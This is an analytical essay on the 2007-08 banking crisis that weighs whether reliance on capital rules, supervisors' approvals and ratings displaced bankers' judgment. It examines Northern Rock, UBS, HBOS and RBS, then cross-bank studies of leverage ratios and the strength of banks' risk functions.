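This is evidence against the simplest claim about supervisors, that a particular style of supervision displaced judgment and so caused the failures. It also gives less reason to expect much from more intrusive supervision alone, since a supervisor can visit a bank every week and spend each visit checking files instead of judging its risks.

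A comparison of four countries can't establish much more than that. Their rules differed as well as their supervision. Canada capped leverage, for example, and Spain required full capital for conduits. Such differences could hide a real effect of supervisory style. The comparison might also miss a failing that all four shared. The FSA thought that supervisors in many countries, not only the UK, had paid too little attention to risk across the financial system and to whether banks' business models could last. The comparison doesn't test what bankers believed either, since a board can take comfort from an intrusive supervisor as easily as from a distant one.

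### Telling the explanations apart

Imagine that in 2006 a director asks what the bank would lose if house prices fell by a quarter.

If pay explains the failures, some of the people involved knew the risk judgment was bad and carried on because their bonuses depended on that year's lending. We would also expect them to have been more careful with their own money than with the bank's. The evidence on chief executives' shares and managers' homes suggests they weren't, but it doesn't cover most traders.

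If shared belief caused the failures, the director would be told that house prices don't fall that far. The bank's own stress tests would assume mild falls, even where staff took the tests seriously, and people not covered by any capital rule would make the same mistake, as homebuyers and investors did.

On this explanation, weak rules would matter even if the director received a careful and honest answer, because a bank's survival depends on how much loss its capital can really absorb. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that, among the deposit-taking banks in their sample, those with higher tier 1 ratios did better in the crisis. But cautious bankers may hold more capital and also make safer loans, so this does not show that capital alone made the difference.

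The compliance explanation predicts that when someone raised a concern about housing, someone else answered that the capital ratio was well above the minimum and the FSA had raised no objection, and the board moved on without discussing housing itself. Board minutes, letters from supervisors and later testimony sometimes record such exchanges, which share returns and property records cannot show.

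## What managers and supervisors believed at Northern Rock, UBS, HBOS and RBS

Most of what bankers and supervisors have said about their own reasoning dates from after the crisis, when they had reputations to protect. A director who says he relied on an approved capital ratio sounds more responsible than one who says he never asked how the bank would fund itself in a bad month. A supervisor who blames a mistaken philosophy of regulation shares the blame with colleagues in other countries. Both benefit if the public accepts that nobody could have foreseen the crisis. These explanations may be true, but statements made before the failure are better evidence of what people believed, because the speakers did not yet know what they would need to excuse. Many early statements are also biased, because banks wrote them to attract investors.

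### Northern Rock's new risk weights

Northern Rock's assets grew from £15.8bn at the end of 1997 to £101.0bn at the end of 2006, when about 86% were residential mortgages. The bank paid for most of this growth by borrowing in financial markets and selling securities backed by its loans. Before the bank adopted Basel II, the rating agency DBRS noted in a press release that the bank's assets were close to 50 times its equity, so a loss of about 2% on the assets would wipe out the equity. But DBRS added that leverage was "more conservative" on a risk-adjusted basis, and cited a tier 1 capital ratio of 7.7%.

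Turner criticised bank boards for similar reasoning. DBRS saw a clear warning, and a risk-weighted ratio then made it look less serious. But the agency also described the mortgages as conservative, so the ratio may only have confirmed what its analysts already thought.

On 29 June 2007 the FSA told Northern Rock that it could calculate risk weights from its own estimates. The bank reported in its half-year results on 25 July that the risk weight on its mortgages had fallen from 50% to the "mid-teens". *Northern Rock* (2007), a blog post from that December, reproduces long passages from the results. If "mid-teens" meant 15%, the minimum capital for £100m of mortgages fell by 70%.

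| Rule | Risk weight | Capital for £100m of mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| Basel I | 50% | £4m |
| Basel II, standardised weight for loans of up to 80% of a home's value | 35% | £2.8m |
| Basel II, Northern Rock's own estimates | about 15% | about £1.2m |

Across the whole bank, risk-weighted assets at the end of June were about £33.9bn under Basel I and £18.9bn under Basel II. The 8% minimum capital requirement was therefore £2.7bn under Basel I and £1.5bn under Basel II, before any extra capital the FSA asked for. Northern Rock could not have paid out the whole difference at once, because the usual transitional floors would have kept its minimum to about £0.14bn below the Basel I level in the first year and £0.27bn below it in the second. The bank expected a capital surplus over three to four years, and planned to return up to £300m to £400m to shareholders in that time as it sold assets that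 needed a lot of capital.

The directors immediately raised the interim dividend by 30.3%, from 10.9p to 14.2p a share, and said they would pay out about 50% of underlying earnings in future instead of about 40%. The bank attributed the increase to "the benefits of Basle II".

The run on Northern Rock's branches began on Friday 14 September, 11 weeks after the approval. The dividend had not reduced the bank's cash by then, because the bank was not due to pay it until 26 October. But it is evidence that in July the directors thought the bank had more capital than it needed.

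### How an approval becomes an endorsement

The FSA's approval covered a method for estimating losses on loans, but not how Northern Rock borrowed money, how quickly it grew or what it paid its shareholders.

An approval of this kind can still look like a judgment on the whole bank. A lender believes that its mortgages are safe, and its loss records from good years support that belief. The supervisor examines and approves the lender's method. The Basel formula then produces a low capital requirement, which the lender presents to investors as a sign that its mortgages are safe. The supervisor now seems to endorse the lender's belief, although it checked only the method and added no new evidence about the borrowers. If investors also assume that the supervisor examined the bank's funding, the approval will reassure them about a risk it did not cover.

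Northern Rock's own statements show part of this sequence. In the spring of 2007 the bank expected to gain from Basel II because of the "low risk nature" of its lending, according to MPA's *Northern Rock reveals strong Q1 trading*. In July it wrote that the new risk weights reflected the low risk of its loans. The bank had predicted low risk weights because it believed its mortgages were safe, and then treated those weights as a reflection of that safety.

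Northern Rock's chief executive, Adam Applegarth, also regarded the FSA's approval as permission to move ahead. When he warned investors in June that profits would fall short of target, he said that with the approval "the next stage of our strategic development can start", as MPA's *Rising rates blamed for profit warnings* reported. The bank would continue to add large volumes of mortgages, although by then it knew that its funding was becoming more expensive. The Irish Times' *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%* reports the higher dividend and planned share buy-back alongside a repeated warning that funding costs would slow profit growth.

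The bank promised to keep enough capital to support its existing credit ratings, so the regulator's minimum was not its only standard. This is some evidence that it did not substitute compliance for its own judgment of risk. But DBRS, a rating agency, had been reassured by the bank's regulatory capital ratio. If other agencies were too, satisfying them was a less independent check than it seemed.

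The FSA's approval explains Northern Rock's dividend much better than it explains the bank's failure. Northern Rock believed its mortgages were low-risk before the approval, and it had come to depend on financial markets for funding over several years under Basel I. If the FSA had rejected the application in June, the bank would still have entered August with the same loans and the same need to keep borrowing.

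### What Northern Rock's directors and supervisors said afterwards

Four Northern Rock directors gave evidence to the Treasury Committee on 16 October 2007 (UK Parliament, list of hearings). Applegarth said the bank had tested its business model against a 40% fall in house prices. It had not tested for global markets freezing overnight, which he said had been "deemed implausible" (The Independent, *Rock chiefs say they were victims of circumstance*). The chairman, Matt Ridley, told the committee that the business model "was a good one" but could not cope when the money markets unexpectedly seized up (BBC report, *Northern Rock bosses facing MPs*, copy stored by News Sniffer).

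If Applegarth described the test accurately, somebody at Northern Rock had tested its exposure to housing more severely than any capital rule required. A board that thought compliance made it safe would have had little reason to do that. His account fits a different mistake, which was to examine the risk of bad loans but dismiss the risk of losing funding. But he was defending himself a month after the run, and the phrase "deemed implausible" leaves out who made that judgment and whether anyone disagreed.

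The Treasury Committee rejected the defence in its January 2008 report, *The run on the Rock* (*Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*). It called the directors the "principal authors" of Northern Rock's difficulties and described their business model as reckless because it relied too heavily on borrowing in wholesale markets. It also found that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty to stop the bank from endangering the financial system.

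Northern Rock may not have been fully compliant. Property Week, citing an article in The Times about the FSA's review of its own supervision, reported that the bank had breached capital rules about six months before its collapse without telling shareholders. The bank had published a capital ratio of 9.74% for the end of March 2007, so it may have fallen below the FSA's confidential guidance, which could be well above 8%. Directors who knew about the breach could not have taken comfort from a clean record, but they could have thought the approval in June had ended the problem, because it cut the requirement.

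Supervisors were also thinking about capital and loans when the bank ran short of cash. In its September notice announcing emergency lending, the Bank of England wrote that the FSA judged Northern Rock solvent, with more capital than the rules required and a good loan book. Officials needed to calm depositors and justify lending to the bank, so the notice is not a neutral record of what they thought. Even if all three assurances were correct, depositors could not tell from them whether the bank would have enough cash in the next few days.

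The FSA's explanation changed over the following months. Its chairman, Sir Callum McCarthy, told the Treasury Committee that the FSA had not failed in its duties and that it was "nearly impossible" to predict the effects of the credit crunch, according to *FSA under fire over Northern Rock*. He conceded that the FSA's stress tests had been incomplete. In March 2008, after an internal audit, the FSA admitted four main failings. One was that supervisors had not followed up rigorously on how changing markets could hurt Northern Rock's business model, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*. The FSA's board added that better supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome.

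None of this shows that supervisors believed the bank was safe because it met the rules. The auditors' criticism suggests that the supervisors paid too little attention to form a sound view. The CFO reported that from at least January 2005 the bank's supervisors had belonged to a team that did not mainly deal with banks. A supervisor with little experience of banks might well put extra trust in an approved model, but might also fail to notice a funding problem.

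### The positions missing from UBS's risk reports

UBS, a large Swiss bank, survived the crisis but wrote down about $42.8bn of assets in 2007 and the first half of 2008, far more than most of its competitors. Its supervisor, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, investigated what had gone wrong before August 2007 and published a summary, *Subprime Crisis* (2008). About half of the write-downs, $21.7bn, came from assets that the bank had considered almost free of risk.

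These were "super senior" layers of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To create a CDO, a UBS desk bought securities backed by mortgages and other loans, pooled them, and divided the claims on the pool into layers. Losses reduce the lowest layer first, so the super senior layer at the top loses money only after every layer below it has been wiped out. Rating agencies gave it their highest rating, AAA. It paid so little interest that few outsiders wanted it, and UBS kept it in its trading book. By the start of the crisis the bank held about $50bn of super seniors.

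A simplified example shows why the rating was misleading. Suppose a CDO owns $1,000m of mortgage securities, and UBS keeps the top $600m of the CDO. Each security loses nothing until losses on the mortgages behind it reach 5%, and is worthless once they reach 8%. If mortgage losses are 5% everywhere, UBS loses nothing. At 6.5%, each security has lost half its value, which wipes out the $400m that absorbs losses first and costs UBS $100m. At 8%, UBS loses all $600m. A small change in mortgage losses can turn a very safe holding into a worthless one if the same fall in house prices hits all the securities together. Neither the rating agencies nor UBS took this sensitivity into account.

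The bank's risk system then relied on the rating. UBS treated super seniors as "VaR neutral", meaning that buying more of them did not increase its value at risk, so they dropped out of key internal reports. Most business lines had no dollar limit on their super senior holdings.

UBS's reports also left out positions that it considered hedged, even though some of the hedges covered only the first 2–4% of losses. If the bank held $10bn of super seniors with protection against the first 3% of losses, the hedge would pay at most $300m, but senior managers would see no exposure. If the holding then lost 40% of its value, UBS would bear $3.7bn of the loss.

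A limit on total assets might have revealed the problem, but UBS had never regarded the size of its balance sheet as a useful measure of risk. In March 2007 one of its risk committees turned down a request for hard limits on the balance sheet, and UBS did not introduce them until the middle of the year. The bank also lent to all its desks on the same favourable terms, whatever they bought. Super seniors earned so little per dollar that a desk had to hold a very large amount to make a worthwhile profit, and cheap funding made this possible.

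### What UBS's risk staff asked

Risk staff at UBS checked whether each transaction met the approval requirements, often after the desk had acquired the position, when refusing it would have been difficult. They did not ask how much the bank would hold in total if it kept approving similar trades. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission thought that reviewing one type of hedged trade as a new line of business might have led to a limit on such trades. UBS was preparing such a review when the market collapsed in mid-2007.

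UBS's data systems held too little information about the age and quality of the mortgages behind its securities. Its staff assumed they could sell the $50bn of super seniors at short notice or buy more protection. They also gave too little thought to whether the insurers that had sold some of the protection could pay if many CDOs lost value at once.

Part of this looks like box-ticking. Traders found the controls tedious and pressed for quick decisions, and the Commission observed that risk staff tended to do their checks as quickly and sparingly as possible. UBS's internal auditors repeatedly criticised the investment bank's computer systems and approval procedures, but in their many investigations they never warned about subprime securities. On Power's argument, we would expect auditors to find faults in procedures more easily than dangerous assets.

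Yet people at UBS did use judgment when a risk was visible. UBS repeatedly refused its investment bank's requests for higher limits and for particular loans to heavily indebted companies. It preferred securities to loans because it had lost a lot of money on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s and wanted assets it could sell. This was a sensible lesson, but UBS applied it to securities that became impossible to sell. The desk that managed the bank's spare cash made the same mistake when it put part of the money into AAA-rated securities that it expected to be able to sell within a month. UBS later wrote down $1.99bn on them.

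Dillon Read Capital Management, an investment business that UBS had set up and then closed, lost money on similar assets. While reviewing those losses, UBS's internal auditors warned a risk committee that AAA-rated CDOs could deteriorate suddenly. The committee asked for a closer look at the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived only after the crisis had begun. Analysts elsewhere in UBS had published pessimistic research on the subprime market, but they did not expect AAA-rated securities to be affected.

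### Trust in the bank's own controls

The best evidence that UBS's managers were sincere is what they did in the spring of 2007. The investment bank bought and kept more super seniors in the second quarter. In a paper from the end of May, its bond managers wrote that they expected securitisation to grow considerably and that this growth would require much higher VaR limits. Internal reports to senior management remained optimistic until the middle of the year.

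The Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken on incalculable risks for bigger bonuses, or that risk staff had seen the danger and ignored it. It concluded that the people who built up the positions had relied on the "presumed robustness" of the bank's risk management and control. They took passing the checks and staying within the limits as evidence that the bank was protected.

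This is closer to the substitution than anything in Northern Rock's record, but the rules were mostly UBS's own. The regulatory requirement for super seniors was also small because of their rating and low VaR, which made them cheaper to hold and removed one possible source of warning. The Commission did not report that anyone cited this requirement as proof of safety.

This account also warrants caution. The Commission based its investigation partly on UBS's own inquiry and on discussions with the people responsible. It confirmed the causes UBS had identified, but UBS had not tried to weigh them against each other. Managers also had an obvious reason to tell investigators they had trusted the controls, since the alternative was to admit they had gambled. The purchases in the spring of 2007 make their explanation more believable, though a manager chasing a competitor's profits might have bought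 the same assets.

The Commission had supervised UBS throughout the boom, so it was not a disinterested judge either. It held that UBS had violated its legal duty to conduct its business properly. Of supervisors, including itself, it wrote only that they too had failed to recognise the risks in time. It did not explain in the public summary what its own staff had asked UBS, or whether they had been reassured by the bank's VaR. It also wrote that nobody could have foreseen the practical consequences of the crisis or its speed. That judgment is generous, because the Commission found that some competitors had started to reduce their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006.

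### HBOS and the "triumph of process"

In April 2013 a parliamentary inquiry into banking standards reported on the failure of HBOS. It called the bank's board "a model of self-delusion, of the triumph of process over purpose", as quoted in *UK* (2013), a post on a corporate law blog. Of the official verdicts on the four banks, this one most resembles the claim that compliance replaced judgment.

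"Self-delusion" suggests that the directors believed their own account of the bank and were not merely ticking boxes. But the process could have been the board's own routine of papers and committees, with little connection to capital rules or the FSA. The inquiry also reached its verdict almost five years after the failure. Minutes from 2006 or 2007 would be better evidence of the substitution if they showed a director asking about a risky group of loans and being told that the bank had followed its procedures.

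HBOS's former leaders instead presented themselves to the inquiry as victims of unforeseeable events, The Herald reported. Northern Rock's directors had told Parliament much the same in 2007, but the defence is weaker for HBOS. The inquiry estimated that the combined losses of the bank's corporate, international and treasury divisions would have made it insolvent whatever had happened to its funding. Andrew Tyrie, the inquiry's chairman, made this point in the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013). Even if a severe recession caused the losses, a bank chooses its borrowers, and part of judging a loan is asking whether the borrower could survive a recession.

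HBOS also shows how little a supervisor could have learned from directors' credentials. Its chairman, Lord Stevenson, suspected that all its board members had banking qualifications, and its chief executive, Andy Hornby, had an MBA focused on finance. Turner told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that the top executives of HBOS and RBS had much the same formal qualifications as those of HSBC and Standard Chartered, which came through the crisis far better.

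If Turner was right that the FSA supervised HBOS competently but in a mistaken style, that explains how supervisors could have missed the bad loans, but not why HBOS made them.

Working around capital rules was probably a minor factor at HBOS, whose conduits had saved it only a modest amount of capital. The losses the inquiry identified came from three divisions, including ordinary corporate lending, where directors could approve bad loans even if they understood the Basel rules.

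### RBS and the word "endorsed"

RBS was unusually explicit about its supervisor's approval. It told investors in its results for the first half of 2007 that the FSA "has endorsed our Basel II programme" and that it would be one of a small group of institutions allowed to use the advanced approach to credit risk (reproduced in American Banker, *Royal Bank Scotland 1st Half Table Of Financial Results*).

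The FSA had agreed that RBS could use its own estimates to calculate capital, and the bank described this in terms that suggested it was a mark of distinction. RBS also said that it had managed its balance sheet carefully, and cited regulatory measures as evidence. Its risk-weighted assets had grown by 9% in a year, and its tier 1 ratio was 7.4%, in the middle of its 7–8% target range. An investor could not tell from either figure how much common equity the bank had compared with its total assets.

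RBS's published tier 1 ratio of 7.4% looked comfortable in August 2007. By the end of the year, after RBS had bought parts of ABN AMRO, its common equity ratio was only about 2% on the stricter Basel III definition. The gap comes partly from the change of definition and partly from what happened in the second half of the year, and investors who relied on the August ratio had little warning of either.

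However, RBS wrote this statement for shareholders, and companies routinely mention good news from their regulators. The statement does not show that the directors took the approval as evidence that buying ABN AMRO was safe. They may have made an error of judgment unrelated to Basel II, such as wrongly expecting the deal to make money or paying little attention to what the bank was buying.

The FSA's judgment in April 2008 that RBS still met its legal requirements is also hard to interpret. It would be an example of the substitution only if FSA staff had concluded from the bank's legal position that its capital was adequate, and the judgment alone does not show whether they did. At least one person at RBS was worried enough to warn the FSA that the bank might have fallen below its guidance.

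Sir Tom McKillop, the former chairman of RBS, later told the Treasury Committee that the FSA had supervised the bank in a "close and continuous" way. This was the FSA's own name for its regular meetings with large banks, so he may just have been describing the arrangement. The remark was also useful to him as a former chairman because it reminded the committee that the regulator had been watching the bank.

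### Which explanation fits each bank

Mervyn King, the Governor of the Bank of England, told the Treasury Committee how he thought bankers would have answered a regulator who warned them before 2007 that they were taking too much risk. They would have said that their own risk assessors were cleverer than the regulator's, and that they had made huge profits for almost ten years. He did not imagine them citing their capital ratios. King was arguing that regulators can do little to restrain a boom, so he had a reason to make the bankers sound hard to persuade. But if he was right, profits did more than compliance to convince them that they were safe.

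Bankers may also have left some risks to the regulator. John Varley of Barclays, a bank that did not fail, told the committee that the "big miss" in supervision was the build-up of risk across the financial system. He wanted a regulator with an explicit duty to look for it. This was a reasonable request, because a bank cannot easily see its competitors' positions, but it also placed the most important oversight of the period outside the banks.

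Misjudgment is the best single explanation for what happened at all four banks, although the evidence is weakest for RBS. Getting approvals and meeting control requirements seem to have made some of the misjudgments easier to sustain.

| Bank | Belief in compliance | Gaming of rules | Plain misjudgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock | Partial: the bank used the FSA's approval to justify a higher dividend | Some: it planned to sell assets because they needed a lot of capital | Best fit: its directors did not expect funding markets to close |
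| UBS | Strong for the bank's own limits and checks, weak for regulators' rules | Little evidence | Best fit: staff trusted AAA ratings and assumed they could sell |
| HBOS | Possible: the parliamentary inquiry blamed process, but in general terms | Some: its conduits saved a modest amount of capital | Best fit: losses, including those on corporate lending, were enough to make it insolvent |
| RBS | Possible: it advertised the FSA's approval to investors | Little evidence | Most likely: the purchase of ABN AMRO contributed heavily to its failure |

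## Whether capital ratios and strong risk functions predicted which banks survived

Northern Rock, UBS, HBOS and RBS all failed or lost heavily, so their records can't show whether the banks that came through the crisis had thought differently. A surviving bank's directors may have trusted its capital ratio just as much, and the bank may have survived because it held better loans. Several researchers have therefore compared large numbers of banks, although they know far less about each one than Parliament learned about Northern Rock.

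### Same rules, different outcomes

In the preface to *A review of corporate governance in UK banks*, Walker noted that banks in the same country, in the same markets and under the same regulation had "such massively different outcomes". He thought only differences in how the banks were run could fully explain this. If he was right, the rules cannot have forced bankers to replace judgment with compliance. HSBC and Standard Chartered had the same supervisor as HBOS and RBS but came through the crisis far better.

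But the rules may still have allowed boards to substitute compliance for judgment about risk. The capital minimum was so low that a board could meet it, stop thinking about risk, and ruin its bank while a more careful competitor survived. Lax rules would therefore tend to produce the wide spread of outcomes that Walker observed.

Walker also overstated how much the way banks were run explained which ones survived. Standard Chartered did most of its business in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, which protected it from a fall in British property prices regardless of what questions its directors asked in 2006. Choosing where to lend is part of running a bank, but a board can inherit that choice from people who retired decades earlier.

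He thought the main deficiencies of bank boards had "related much more to patterns of behaviour than to organisation". A board could follow every procedure and still oversee risk badly if its chairman was weak. This makes banks hard to compare, because annual reports describe a bank's organisation but seldom show who challenged whom in a meeting.

### Capital ratios at the largest banks

If a high capital ratio was good evidence of safety, banks with high ratios in 2006 should have failed less often. Andrew Haldane, the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, and his colleague Vasileios Madouros tested this in *The dog and the frisbee* (2012). Their sample was about 100 banks worldwide, each with more than $100bn of assets at the end of 2006. They counted 37 of the banks as failures because they had entered resolution, the official procedure for winding up or restructuring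 a bank, or had needed government intervention.

The banks that failed and those that survived did not differ significantly in their risk-weighted tier 1 ratios. But the banks that failed had started with leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. When Haldane and Madouros put both ratios into one regression, only the leverage ratio helped to predict failure.

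On their estimates, each extra percentage point of leverage ratio (capital divided by total assets) multiplied a bank's odds of failing by about 0.69. For a bank with the sample's average chance of failure, 37%, one more point would have cut that chance to about 29%.

They also compared several measures of capital at 45 of the banks for which they had fuller data. The table gives a measure of fit for each ratio. It is zero if the ratio predicts failure no better than giving every bank the same probability of failure, and it rises towards 1 as predictions improve.

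| Measure of capital | Divided by risk-weighted assets | Divided by total assets |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 0.023 | 0.177 |
| Core tier 1 | 0.070 | 0.203 |
| Market value of the bank's shares | 0.071 | 0.216 |

Removing the risk weights improved the predictions far more than using a stricter definition of capital did. The bottom row is a little surprising, because Turner thought bank share prices had given no warning of the crisis. Investors may have overvalued banks in general and still ranked them in roughly the right order. However, their valuations added very little to what core tier 1 and total assets already showed.

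Haldane and Madouros's data do not fully support their reading of these results as evidence against complicated, model-based risk weights. The ratios date from the end of 2006, before Basel II took effect, so the weights on most loans still came from Basel I's list of five. The test therefore reflects crude weights for loans and model-based requirements for trading books. The ratios would also have been less informative wherever banks had worked around the weights.

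Supervisors' capital demands may also have obscured some of the benefit of risk-weighted capital. The FSA, for example, could ask a bank it considered risky to hold more capital. If risky banks held extra capital and needed it, their ratios would look no worse than those of safe banks, and a comparison would show little relation between capital and survival even though the capital had helped.

Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche (2013) reached a similar result in *Bank Capital*, using share returns in several countries. Differences in capital had little effect on banks' share returns before the crisis. During the crisis, the shares of better-capitalised banks did better, especially among large banks, and the relation was stronger for the leverage ratio than for the risk-weighted ratio. The data in their presentation run from early 2006 to early 2009.

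Share returns have an advantage over a count of failures because every listed bank has them and nobody has to decide what counts as a rescue. But they measure shareholders' losses, which can be large even when a bank is in no danger of closing. The two studies also cover the same crisis and probably many of the same banks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had covered different crises.

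Differences in banks' tier 1 ratios in 2006 were of very little use in predicting which banks would fail. Any director who took comfort from her bank's ratio was making a serious mistake, but neither study shows how many did. Nobody could compare banks that met the minimum with banks that did not, because nearly all large banks were above it.

### Small American banks

Haldane and Madouros repeated their test on about 8,500 federally insured US banks, most of them small and regional. Of these, 442 had gone into receivership since 2007. In this sample the results reversed, and a low risk-weighted ratio predicted failure while a low leverage ratio on its own did not.

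When both ratios were used together, a higher leverage ratio even predicted more failures. This follows from how the ratios are calculated. Suppose two banks both have capital equal to 10% of risk-weighted assets. If the first has a leverage ratio of 8%, its risk-weighted assets must be 80% of its total assets. If the second has a leverage ratio of 5%, its risk-weighted assets must be 50% of its total assets. The first bank therefore has more assets that regulators consider risky. If such banks failed more often, the Basel weights were measuring real risk.

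A director of a small bank in Ohio could therefore reasonably treat the risk-weighted ratio as evidence of the bank's safety. Haldane and Madouros offered two explanations. American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have led some to buy riskier assets, and only the risk-weighted ratio would show this. Or risk weights may work better for simple banks, whose risks are easier to estimate.

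They tried to choose between these explanations by testing whether a complicated model would beat a simple one even among small banks. They estimated a model with five indicators, including capital, bad loans and liquid assets, on a random group of banks, then used it to predict failures among 4,279 others. They repeated this 10,000 times. With groups of 100 banks, the five-indicator model did worse than each indicator alone, and even worse than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failure. With groups of 1,000 it improved, but still did worse than a single measure of liquidity, which was the share of assets held in cash, deposits at other banks and US government bonds.

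The exercise shows that complicated models need a lot of data. It doesn't explain why risk weights worked for these banks, because the weights were already fixed and nobody had to estimate them from a small sample. The success of the liquidity measure is more informative, because Turner thought supervisors had neglected liquidity risk while they worked on capital rules.

### Complex rules and defensive behaviour

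Haldane and Madouros also argued that complex rules may lead people to "manage to the rules" for fear of breaking them, and to focus on the small print. They cited research on doctors, who may prescribe too many drugs or send too many patients to hospital because they fear a lawsuit. This protects the doctor, but a hospital stay exposes the patient to infection. They thought the same was likely true of bank supervisors.

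The Basel rules grew from 30 pages in Basel I to 347 in Basel II. British banks filled in about 150 entries on the first regulatory returns in 1974. George Blunden, later deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote on a memo about those returns that "we may miss the wood from the trees". By 2012, banks were filling in more than 7,500 entries.

This is close to Power's argument about blame and has the same weakness. Haldane and Madouros had evidence about doctors and the length of rulebooks, but none of a supervisor overlooking a dangerous bank because he was busy with its returns. Their capital results aren't evidence of this either, because a ratio can be a poor predictor when its risk weights are wrong, even if everyone at the bank thinks hard about risk.

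They also argued that Basel I was meant as a backstop to banks' own assessments of risk. Once regulators accepted banks' models in 1996, the capital requirement depended partly on those assessments, so it could no longer serve as a check on them.

### Risk officers with pay and rank

If compliance had replaced judgment, many banks would probably have had risk managers whom nobody listened to. Ellul and Yerramilli's main alternative hypothesis was that banks appoint risk managers without real power "merely to satisfy bank supervisors", while traders and executives decide how much risk to take.

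Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They read each company's public filings and built a yearly index of the strength of its risk function from six questions:

- Does the bank have a chief risk officer for the whole company?
- Is that person an executive officer?
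- Is that person among the five highest-paid executives?
- How large is the chief risk officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, compared with the chief executive's?
- Does at least one independent director on the board's risk committee have experience in finance?
- Does that committee meet more often than the average for other banks?

They combined the answers into a score, using a statistical method that gives more weight to features that tend to occur together. They then compared each bank's average score for 2005 and 2006 with its results in 2007 and 2008, allowing for differences in size, funding and other characteristics.

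Banks with higher scores had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis. They also had less tail risk, which the study defines as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.6% less tail risk in the crisis. It was also associated with a higher return on assets. The difference was 89% of the average return, but this was small in absolute terms because bank profits were so thin in those years.

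The difference was smaller over the longer period from 1995 to 2010. A typical bank's shares lost 4.7% on an average bad day. When a bank's score in the previous year was one standard deviation higher, the loss was about 4.4% in comparisons between different banks and about 4.1% in comparisons of the same bank at different times.

This is evidence against the idea that risk functions were generally for show, though some may have been. In 1994 only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer, but by 2008 all of them did, so having one no longer distinguished one bank from another. The index mostly measures whether the officer had rank and pay, and whether the board's committee was active. A bank that had appointed a powerless officer to please its supervisor would get a low score, and banks with low scores did worse.

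Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied up to 372 American banks. They found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had higher returns on equity in the crisis, and smaller losses on their shares, than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. One explanation is that a chief executive can quietly ignore a subordinate's warning, whereas a board that hears it directly has to respond.

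Aebi and colleagues found that more conventional signs of good governance, such as board independence and the chief executive's shareholding, mostly had no significant relation to performance, and sometimes a negative one. These features are meant to make managers serve shareholders, who may have wanted more risk.

### Cause or symptom

A strong risk function might restrain traders, or it might just be something cautious managers like to have. In the second case, giving a reckless bank a well-paid chief risk officer would achieve little. Ellul and Yerramilli thought both explanations were important in practice and very difficult to separate.

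Some of Ellul and Yerramilli's results suggest that a bank's attitude to risk changes slowly. Russia's default in 1998 caused heavy losses at many banks and gave those that suffered most good reason to improve their controls. But the American banks with the highest tail risk that year had weaker risk functions than other banks over the following decade, and did not strengthen them any faster. Ellul and Yerramilli cite Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, who found that the financial institutions that did worst in 1998 were also among the worst performers in 2007 and 2008.

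Comparing a bank with itself in other years removes the effect of any attitude that stays constant, and the relation with tail risk remained in this comparison. But a new chief executive who dislikes risk might both promote the risk officer and sell dangerous assets. To account for such changes, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. A bank whose peers had done so was likely to have done the same, and its peers' decisions should not depend on its own appetite for risk. Banks that scored higher for this reason also did better in the crisis. This makes a causal effect more plausible, although banks of similar size also share other things, such as how closely supervisors watch them.

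How the effect would have worked is less clear. Strong risk officers may have kept their banks out of mortgage securities. Banks with higher scores did hold fewer mortgage securities without a guarantee from a government-sponsored agency, but this relation was no longer statistically significant once the study allowed for the largest banks' disproportionate holdings.

The board's risk committee seems to have mattered at least as much as the risk officer. When Ellul and Yerramilli examined the two separately, higher relative pay for the officer was associated mainly with higher profits in the crisis, while an active and experienced committee was associated with fewer bad loans, less tail risk and better share returns. In about 69% of their yearly observations, no independent director on the committee had worked in finance.

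These results measure profits, bad loans and share prices rather than survival, and many of the banks benefited from public support. That support also complicates Haldane and Madouros's list of failures. The list may include banks that received government help but could have managed without it. It may also leave out banks that survived only because a government rescued a firm they depended on, as many European banks depended on AIG.

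### Eleven large firms at the end of 2007

Statistical studies cannot show whether anyone at a bank questioned a price or a credit rating, but supervisors can ask the bank's managers. In the autumn of 2007, seven agencies from France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States sent a long questionnaire to eleven of the largest banks and securities firms. They met senior managers in November and compared the practices of firms that had lost a lot with those of firms that had lost less. The Senior Supervisors Group published the results in *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008).

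The firms had generally entered the crisis with capital well above regulatory requirements. Their largest losses came from securities backed by US subprime mortgages, especially the super senior layers of CDOs they had decided to keep, the same kind of asset that had hurt UBS. According to the supervisors, the firms held far more of these assets than their understanding of the risks justified.

Managers at the more successful firms used their own critical judgment to value complex securities, both before and after the trouble began. They looked at a wide range of risk measures and could quickly change the assumptions behind them. They shared information across departments, and cash managers often worked closely with risk managers. They also made more use of scenarios in their stress tests.

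Some of the firms that lost more had relied on credit ratings. A new kind of CDO had no long price history, so these firms assumed that a top-rated super senior layer would be as stable as corporate bonds with the same rating, as Risk.net reported in *Banks relied too much on ratings, supervisors say*. For example, if the prices of top-rated corporate bonds had rarely moved by more than 1% in a month, a risk model would treat a $10bn super senior holding as unlikely to lose more than $100m in a month, although nobody had examined the underlying mortgages.

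This is the best cross-firm evidence that some bankers relied on an outside approval instead of their own assessment while their competitors did not. But the approval came from a rating agency, and the supervisors did not report that anyone stopped asking questions because their bank had met a capital rule.

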